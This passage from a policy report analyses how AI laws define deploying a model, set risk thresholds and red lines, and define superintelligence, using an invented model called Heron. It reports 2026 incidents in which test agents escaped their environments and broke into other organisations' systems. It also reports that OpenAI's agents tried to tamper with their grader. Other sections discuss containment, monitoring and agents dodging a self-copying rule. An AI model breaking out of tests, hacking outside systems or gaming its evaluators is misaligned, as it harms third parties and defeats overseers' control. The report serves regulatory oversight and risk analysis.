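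Another problem is that a recital can help a court interpret a law but can't override its articles. Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to developers, covers putting systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Pistillo suggests that legislators may have seen no need to mention putting models into service in the article because the recital already dealt with it. That may be right, but it means his case for models relies heavily on the recital, while his case for systems rests on an article. Kwon and Casper read the Act much as he does but note that its key boundaries are untested.

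#### The research exemptions

A developer might also claim that its internal model is exempt because it does scientific research. This exemption applies only if the developer built and uses the model solely for that purpose. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither.

Pistillo looks for a test in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, an experiment is scientific if it happens under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of the substance a year, while scaling up production counts as product development. By analogy, training a small model to find out how its internal computations work would be scientific, but improving the efficiency of the chips that train commercial models would not.

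He draws only a limited analogy. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, so size alone can't determine whether a project is scientific. Purpose is also hard to use as a test, because a method from a purely scientific experiment may end up in next year's model. EU data protection law also defines scientific research more broadly, including applied and privately funded work.

The exemption for work done before a system is placed on the market or put into service is broader but ends sooner. Pistillo reads it as covering Northlake's training and testing of Heron in January and ending when the staff start work in February. He is less sure which activities it covers before then. Planning and experiments probably qualify, but the Act is unclear on whether every stage of training does.

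### Three gaps in the rules for internal use

Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. They found gaps in scope, timing and what regulators know.

US legislation has this gap in scope too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could mean many users, long hours, deep access to the company's computers or heavy reliance on the results. Fifty engineers who let Heron run experiments overnight may create more risk than 5,000 employees who ask it to tidy their emails. The federal bill would ban deployment by developers that don't comply with it, but it defines deploying as releasing a model outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore refuse to cooperate and keep using its model internally without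 triggering the ban.

The timing problem arises because these laws treat a model as a series of versions. Customers want a product that behaves the same way from week to week, but a company can change its internal model every day. Suppose Northlake assesses Heron in February. In March it trains Heron further on the company's own code, lets it launch experiments and connects it to other models. Each change may look minor, and Northlake decides which ones are big enough to matter. California would get its quarterly summary, but by then Heron might be able to do much more than it could in February. The EU's Code of Practice fits this case better because it calls for a new assessment when a model gets new tools or much more computing power, though it still relies on the company's judgment.

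Regulators also struggle to ask about a model they don't know exists. Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it and researchers study it, but neither happens with an internal model. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department would first need to know which developer to ask. New York's disclosure statement identifies the developers but doesn't list their internal models. The Code of Practice requires the detailed risk report when a model goes on the market, so for an internal model the Commission mainly sees a general description of company policy. By contrast, US inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

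Kwon and Casper don't think better drafting would solve all of this. An engineer who uses Heron to write code gets work done and also finds out where Heron fails, which is part of developing it. If the law treats that as deployment, it may burden a lot of harmless research, but if it doesn't, a company can keep calling its model experimental for as long as it likes.

### The tests that reached other companies

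The argument about scope became practical in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Claude should have been working in a simulation but had access to the real internet because of a mistake at Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test of its own.

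None of this looks like deployment under SB 53. OpenAI's models had no outside users, and a firm that tests Claude for Anthropic falls under the exception for evaluation. California's duty to report critical safety incidents may not apply either. Most kinds of incident on the law's list involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get past the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if the developer designed a test to provoke the deception. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the system grading them, which might qualify.

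#### What the Commission holds

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission then described its powers somewhat inconsistently. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes its September position that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". She also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. If OpenAI owed a report about that, the Act must apply to at least some activity during testing.

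By October the claim was narrower. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a statement from an unnamed Commission official: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

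#### What its critics hold

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests, and he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer put an escaped agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, is less certain. He told Soares that lawyers have reached no clear consensus, and that the question is difficult because the Act is a product law, built around the moment when somebody puts a product on the market.

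Scannell seems right about the Act's wording. "Placing on the market" and "putting into service" both mean supplying something, and OpenAI didn't supply its agents to Hugging Face. The testing exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and these companies meant their tests to stay in a simulation. Pistillo's argument about internal use doesn't help the Commission either, because he too leaves testing before internal use outside the Act.

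The Commission's better argument is that the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks during development as well as after release. This argument doesn't treat the escape as a kind of deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic would be at fault for how they prepared the tests, wherever the agents ended up. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

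That argument still works only if the Act covers the models that attacked Hugging Face, and the public never had access to them. The Commission might have to show that they were versions of a model already on sale, or that OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using them for ordinary work. Relying on the second would revive the dispute about internal use.

#### Where the proceedings stand

The Commission's AI Office found the documents that the companies had handed over voluntarily insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its first such requests to leading developers asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. According to KultureGeek, OpenAI and Anthropic each got two requests, and the Commission had their answers by 24 November. It wants to know how many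 incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and what the two companies have changed since.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. If it does, it can fine that company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

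A fine may be the Commission's most useful penalty. The Commission can also restrict a model in the EU or order its recall, but that does little about a model that was never on sale there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can answer that it has shut the model down and now uses another. He would rather regulators spelled out what they can require for the future, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

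In the United States, the companies face claims under other laws. A non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that he described the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A law against breaking into computers normally applies whether or not the software that broke in was for sale. The definition of deployment still matters because it determines what a developer has to do before any damage occurs, while a lawsuit comes afterwards.

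### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI set out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. These avoid some of these problems, because the company counts a model as deployed once its own staff rely on it for practical work. Heron would need a safety review before February, when the staff got it, and another before June. The outside testing in April doesn't clearly fit any of the stages.

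OpenAI's protections change by stage. During research, when it is least sure how a model will behave, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models constantly try to break out. Once employees have a model, it needs wider access to be useful, so the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on limits built into the surrounding system. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

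A review before staff use wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models involved were still being tested. During testing, OpenAI depends on isolation to contain its models, and it now says it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

OpenAI also runs the reviews itself. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions, so it hasn't committed to having the group examine each one. A company post isn't legally binding, but if OpenAI puts the same stages into the framework it must publish under SB 53, it will have to follow them, and California could penalise it for skipping a review.

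## What should trigger the label "risky"?

After lawmakers define what counts as deploying a model, they have to decide which deployments are dangerous enough to need special conditions. They can choose from five kinds of trigger, which differ in what someone has to measure and how early anyone can tell whether a deployment meets them.

| Trigger | What someone measures | When they can know it |
|---|---|---|
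| Training compute | The number of operations used to train the model | Before training, from the developer's plans |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | During training or after it |
| Estimated risk | How likely a harm is and how bad it would be | Before release, but only roughly |
| Setting of use | Who can reach the model, with which tools and safeguards | At release, and again whenever the setting changes |
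| Red line | Whether a system has a forbidden purpose or does a forbidden thing | In advance for a purpose, often only afterwards for behaviour |

The earliest measurements give a regulator the least information. Before it buys the chips, Northlake knows roughly how much computation Heron will need, but that number doesn't show whether Heron can help anyone make a weapon. Northlake may not have a good estimate of the harm Heron causes until people have used it for years.

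### Training compute

Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so some laws set a threshold for training compute. California, New York and, since July 2026, Illinois set it at 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act applies its stricter duties to general-purpose models above 10^25. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models had passed 10^26, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A recent executive order from President Trump, which sets up voluntary oversight of frontier models, gives no number and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

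A compute threshold can apply to companies that nobody had in mind. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a narrower job). *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. If Airbnb fine-tuned a big enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer.

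Leaving out the original training run would cause the opposite problem, because a start-up could build a near-frontier product on somebody else's model without being covered by the law. Sometimes outsiders can't work out the total computation. Alibaba, for example, didn't disclose how much Qwen took. Curl would count the total but cover only companies with a substantial business in developing AI.

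Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less computation. Suppose Northlake spends 2 × 10^26 operations on Heron and then 2 × 10^25 on a student called Wren. Wren is below the American line by a factor of five. Northlake could keep Heron for its own staff, sell only Wren, and arguably never publish a transparency report under SB 53. A rival that trained a student on millions of Heron's answers might not count as a frontier developer. Wren would still be above the EU's line, but a student trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would not.

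Curl suggests that California may have to count the teacher's computation as well, which would put Wren at 2.2 × 10^26. This would close the gap for Northlake, but it is too broad, because a university that trained a spelling corrector on a few thousand of Heron's answers would also have to count all of Heron's computation. To tell the two cases apart, a regulator would need to test the student model's capabilities to find out how much it had learned.

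Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look and some early precautions, such as better security. SB 53 mostly works this way. It requires large developers to check whether their models above 10^26 operations are dangerous, rather than treating all such models as dangerous. From 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether to change the definition.

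### Capability

Most companies' if-then commitments use capability thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds for cyberattacks that companies had published by 2025, some of which have since changed. A model reached OpenAI's High level if it could automate a whole operation against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Amazon asked whether a model would let someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Magic, a smaller developer, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find such flaws.

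These thresholds can be too strict because a capability doesn't always lead to harm. Heron might be able to plan a break-in that defenders would easily stop, or that nobody with access to Heron wants to commit. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was.

Thresholds can also be too lax. Jackson and colleagues think companies focus too much on spectacular new attacks. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month, with demands of up to $500,000. The agent scanned for weak points, stole passwords, copied data and wrote the ransom notes. Criminals had done all of these things before, but had usually needed more skill or help. A threshold based on new kinds of attack could easily miss a model that makes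 the old kinds available to many more people.

Whether a model is labelled risky also depends on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which companies rarely define, and on what they compare the model with. Suppose five models in a row each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the model before. The chance goes from 1% to 11%, yet each change looks small. Comparing novices who use the latest model with novices who have no AI would show the whole increase. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did include a number, a doubling of an operator's speed on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

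### Estimated risk

Regulators in older industries often limit the risk itself. In American aviation, a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

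AI laws have adopted half of this idea. SB 53 specifies how bad a catastrophe must be but not how likely.

#### What SB 53 counts as catastrophic

An incident can pass SB 53's limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and still not count as catastrophic. Under the text on AGORA, the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
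- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both a large enough harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the size of the harm and the kinds of conduct side by side, as if any one of them were enough. On that reading, a model that escaped its developer's control but could never hurt anyone would count as a catastrophic risk.

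The table applies the law's wording to invented events to show whether a foreseeable risk of each would count as catastrophic.

| Event | Catastrophic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists follow Heron's expert instructions for a nerve agent and kill 60 people. | Yes | Weapons help, and more than 50 deaths. |
| A hacker uses Heron to shut down hospitals, approving every step. Sixty patients die. | Probably not | A person oversaw the attack, and Heron obeyed its user. |
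| Heron picks the hospitals and runs the same attack alone. | Yes | A cyberattack without meaningful oversight. |
| Heron, unsupervised, commits 1,000 separate frauds worth $2 million each. | Probably not | The total is $2 billion, but no single incident passes $1 billion. |
| Heron escapes Northlake's control and closes a port. Businesses lose $2 billion in trade. | Unclear | Lost trade may not be loss of property. |

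The second row is hard to defend, because sixty people are dead whether or not the hacker was paying attention, and the law was presumably meant to prevent such deaths. Real cases can also fall between the second row and the third. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A court would have to decide whether the human share of such a campaign counts as "meaningful" oversight.

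SB 53 also excludes information that people could find in a substantially similar form elsewhere. Another foundation model (the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model) doesn't count as a source, so Northlake can't excuse Heron by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. Northlake could still argue that the exclusion covers a recipe that a patient reader might assemble from 30 published papers.

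The largest gap is in the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". One developer might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance too small to be material, while another might worry about 1 in a million. SB 53 leaves each large developer to set its own thresholds for when a model could pose such a risk.

#### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues accept that nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to decide a release on the estimate alone. They propose using a risk limit to set capability thresholds instead. Somebody, ideally a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. When a developer finishes a model, it mainly has to test whether the model has reached that level.

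Here is how that might go for Heron and biological attacks, with invented numbers. Each year there are 20 capable attackers. Each has a 5% chance of getting past Heron's safeguards, and Heron's help raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. The expected number of added attacks a year is

20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01

or about one extra attack a century. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, Heron is 100 times over it.

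The same sum can be run backwards. With these safeguards, one attacker a year gets Heron's help, so Heron would stay within the limit only if its help added no more than 0.01 of a percentage point. No practical test could detect so small a difference. Northlake would do better to accept the one-point increase and ask how good its safeguards must be:

0.0001 ÷ (20 × 0.01) = 0.0005

Only one attacker in 2,000 may get through, instead of one in 20. Northlake now has an if-then commitment with numbers on both sides.

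Unfortunately, every one of these numbers is a guess. The next table changes them.

| Assumptions | Attackers a year | Get past safeguards | Added chance of success | Added attacks a year | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 5% | 1 point | 0.01 | 100 |
| Fewer attackers | 2 | 5% | 1 point | 0.001 | 10 |
| Better safeguards | 20 | 0.5% | 1 point | 0.001 | 10 |
| All three low | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1 point | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
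| All three high | 60 | 15% | 3 points | 0.27 | 2,700 |

A tenfold error in one input still leaves Heron well over the limit. Someone could get it under only by being optimistic about all three inputs, but there is so little data that they would be hard to prove wrong. Koessler and colleagues recognize that a company that can't change its limit has a reason to lower its estimate instead. They suggest, among other remedies, giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, which makes it harder for any one of them to steer the total.

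Multiplying the numbers also assumes that they don't depend on one another. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current models assume this with little justification. Perhaps the attackers who can beat Heron's safeguards are the skilled ones, who need its help least. If Heron adds only 0.1 of a point for them, the answer falls to 0.001, even if the average for all 20 attackers is still one point.

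The limit is also debatable. Koessler and colleagues cite industries and countries where the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. By those standards, Heron's limit of 1 in 10,000 is very lax for an attack of that size.

The number of dangers covered by each limit also matters. American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. A developer that accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 from each of 50 separate dangers would be accepting 1 in 200 overall.

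#### Bayesian networks

In their January 2026 white paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues propose handling these doubts with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity has a set of probabilities, and arrows show which quantities affect which. When evidence changes one probability, a program recalculates the others.

Suppose Heron's 5% is the chance that someone has published a trick that defeats its safeguards. If the trick is public, all 20 attackers get through, and otherwise none do. The average is still 0.01 attacks a year. But once someone publishes the trick, the 5% becomes 100% and the estimate rises to 0.2 attacks a year, or 2,000 times the limit. Rerunning a capability test from before the release would show no change, because Heron itself is the same.

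The white paper applies the method to phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to get passwords or money. It breaks the danger into quantities researchers can look up or test, such as how convincing the messages are, how well they are tailored to each victim and how many are sent. In one experiment the paper cites, an automated system got 54% of its targets to click, the same share as human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. An industry group counted about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, though AI may not be the main reason.

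Jackson and colleagues offer this as a method and don't propose a definitive threshold. They acknowledge that some of the available evidence comes from industry reports, which may exaggerate a threat to create demand. A network's answer is also hard to check, because nobody has a dataset of intolerable AI disasters to compare it with. Someone also has to keep the network, including its structure, up to date.

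In the later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with a rival one in which experts estimate the probability of each step in a single attack, from start to finish. The networks are better at showing how multiple factors combine, but standard ones can't represent a loop, such as attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. The field hasn't agreed on a best method, which is awkward for developers in the EU because the Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

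### Setting of use

The figure of 20 attackers depends on who can use Heron. If Northlake offered Heron only to vetted laboratories, there might be one capable attacker a year instead of 20, and the risk would fall from 100 times the limit to five times. Connecting Heron to laboratory equipment could raise the risk again.

A developer knows the setting when it plans a release, but the setting keeps changing as customers add tools and new users arrive. The obvious measures can miss dangerous deployments or flag harmless ones. A rule based on the number of users would rank a homework helper with 100 million users as riskier than an agent that one engineer has connected to the gates of a dam. A rule based on tools would flag the dam agent, but it would also flag many harmless assistants that browse the web or run code.

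Some rules already depend on the setting. The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will apply to software that ranks job applicants but not to the same software ranking films. SB 53's test of "extensive" internal use, which is undefined, also depends on the setting. Meta's 2025 framework would limit access to a model at its highest risk level to a small number of experts. But companies often don't make clear whether their thresholds assume a novice or an expert user, and the user's skill can make a large difference to what the same model enables.

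### Red lines

With a red line, nobody has to estimate the risk or weigh it against the benefits. Treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines take this approach, and the AI Act bans some uses of AI because they pose an "unacceptable risk". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with signatories from around the world, wants clear and verifiable limits on risks that everyone should find unacceptable.

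Red lines are most justified where a mistake would be irreversible and the estimates are poor. As the Heron table shows, someone determined to get a low estimate can usually find one, and a red line removes that opportunity. But it also forbids the occasional deployment that would have been right.

A regulator can check before release whether a developer's plans include a forbidden purpose. Forbidden behaviour is harder to check for in advance, because the first clear evidence is often the behaviour itself. A ban on models breaking into other companies' systems would have covered the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but it would not by itself have stopped the models.

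Red lines need careful wording too. Take the rule "An AI system must not copy itself to another computer without permission." An agent that backs up its own files to another computer an hour after its permission expired has broken the rule but endangered nobody. An agent that rents a server and starts a different model there, with instructions to carry on its work, hasn't broken the rule, because it hasn't copied itself.

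California may soon have to write a rule of this kind. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that include powers to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). A cap is looser than a ban, but it requires someone to measure how much of the work the AI is doing, which raises some of the same difficulties as a capability threshold.

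Lawmakers can use both red lines and probabilities. The workshop paper describes one proposal that would require firm guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events and use probabilities for everything else. This seems sensible as long as the list of forbidden events stays short.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by others, promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Companies could base their thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which a system is used. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to identify such thresholds too.

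In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. They did this for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

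Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, got 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, which was also the median, and xAI and NVIDIA each got 16%. Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) scored lowest. A company that copied its competitors' best-scoring commitment on each criterion would have reached 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

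The companies did especially badly at saying how much risk they would accept. None stated a limit that combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what chance of this would be too high. Its dollar threshold is hundreds of times higher than SB 53's. The companies also gave no measurable target for their safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed. Northlake's figure of one attacker in 2,000 would have been the first such target.

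Most frameworks also had no process for finding dangers that weren't already on the company's list, and many important promises were qualified with "may" or "as appropriate". OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to judge their safeguards by what competitors were doing. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Koessler and colleagues had warned about this sort of comparison in 2024, because each company could then justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others would too.

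There are several reasons to be cautious about the exact ranking. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, so a careful company would score badly if its document was thin, and a company with an excellent document would score well even if it ignored it. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. AI Lab Watch's rating, which counts other evidence, puts Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta. In February 2026, Anthropic also replaced the policy that the researchers had graded. The finding that no framework contained a probability limit is more reliable, since anyone can check it by reading the twelve documents.

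Six companies that made the Seoul promise had still not published a framework by January 2026: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, had neither signed the promise nor published a framework.

Governments are further behind on their part of the agreement. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found no authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds from anyone. California's November recommendations would move toward one by having the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards, but they are not yet law.

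## How have bans, treaties and contracts defined systems too powerful to deploy?

Some proposed red lines cover a whole class of AI system instead of a single use or behaviour. This class is usually called artificial superintelligence, which loosely means AI far more capable than people in most fields. A law or contract needs a more exact definition, because a developer must be able to tell whether its system belongs to the class.

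Northlake's model Heron and two more invented systems make the definitions easier to compare:

- Heron can do roughly what the leading models of late 2026 can do, which includes finding security holes and carrying out a good deal of AI research. As before, it took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.
- Lapwing designs proteins better than any biologist and can do nothing else. It took 10^23 operations.
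- Osprey outperforms human experts at nearly everything and could stop Northlake from shutting it down. It took 10^27 operations.

### Four definitions and three systems

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban building or deploying such a system. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules.

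The bill also lists "precursor" traits, which "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed any one of them, even inside the company that built it. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

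The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has a narrower definition. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill defines a superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition in most domains, and may be able to modify itself to escape control. The bill would require a federal testing programme to assess whether AI might reach that point, but it wouldn't ban such systems. According to the copy on congress.wiki, the programme would also draw up options for the government, including nationalisation. A poor definition in this bill would waste some testers' time, whereas one in the Sanders–Casar bill could send somebody to prison for up to 20 years.

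Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but nobody would have to decide whether a particular model fits that description. People could keep using existing AI.

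On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the new term keeps the old legal meaning, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people.

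The table applies each definition to the three systems.

| Text | Heron | Lapwing | Osprey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill, definition of superintelligence | Depends on which humans it has to beat | No | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill, precursor traits | Yes, because of its AI research | Possibly, if it could help design a biological weapon | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Probably not, unless it could modify itself to escape control | No | Yes, if it can also modify itself |
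| Draft agreement | Northlake could keep using it but couldn't train another | Northlake would need approval to train it | Northlake couldn't train it |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The draft agreement comes from people who think superintelligence could kill everyone, yet it would restrict Heron less than the Sanders–Casar bill would. The agreement would stop Northlake from training a successor but let customers keep using Heron. The bill would make it illegal for Northlake even to keep a copy of Heron.

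The executive order has little practical effect so far. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that it changes no statute and places no duties on companies. But it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence". The order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and no text had appeared by early December. In the meantime, if a contract forbids a federal supplier to use "superintelligence" without defining it, the supplier might think the term means Osprey while the agency might think it means the spam filter.

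### Better than which humans?

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act changed their main definition within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their release of 23 September, republished by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only AI that "exceeds" people across "most domains".

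Suppose Northlake compares Heron with human specialists in 20 domains. Heron exceeds them in seven, matches them in five and does worse in eight. Under the earlier wording, the ban applies because Heron matches or exceeds people in 12 domains, which is arguably a broad range. Under the later wording, the ban doesn't apply because Heron exceeds people in only seven, which isn't most.

Now suppose Northlake compares Heron with ordinary adults, and Heron beats them in 15 domains. The ban then applies under either wording. Which humans Heron is compared with can matter as much as the choice of verb, and neither version specifies whether to use the average person, a specialist or the best person alive.

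Someone also has to decide what counts as a domain. If five of Heron's seven wins over the specialists were in different programming languages, a tester could count them as one domain, "programming". Heron would then have three wins in 16 domains instead of seven in 20.

In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) objects that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent. He would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, and amend them where necessary. He is right that nobody agrees on a definition, though Congress could fix much of the problem by specifying which tests to use and which people to compare the model with. His alternative needs no definition and may be good enough for Lapwing, but it is little use against Osprey because there might be nobody left who could sue.

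The bill's other definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, describes Osprey much better and doesn't require counting domains. As with biological weapons, though, testers would have to rely on easier tasks, such as breaking out of a sealed computer or keeping a plan secret for a month. Whether a model met the definition would also depend on the rest of the world, because a model that could bring down a government with badly protected computers might fail against a better-defended one.

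### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

Reason argues that the precursor list would make current frontier models illegal. It cites the sponsors' September release, which says that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list.

Independent evidence about AI research comes from METR, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had found for March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Reason accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill's wording is "automate *or* greatly accelerate", so a model could meet this criterion by automating research, whatever the speed-up.

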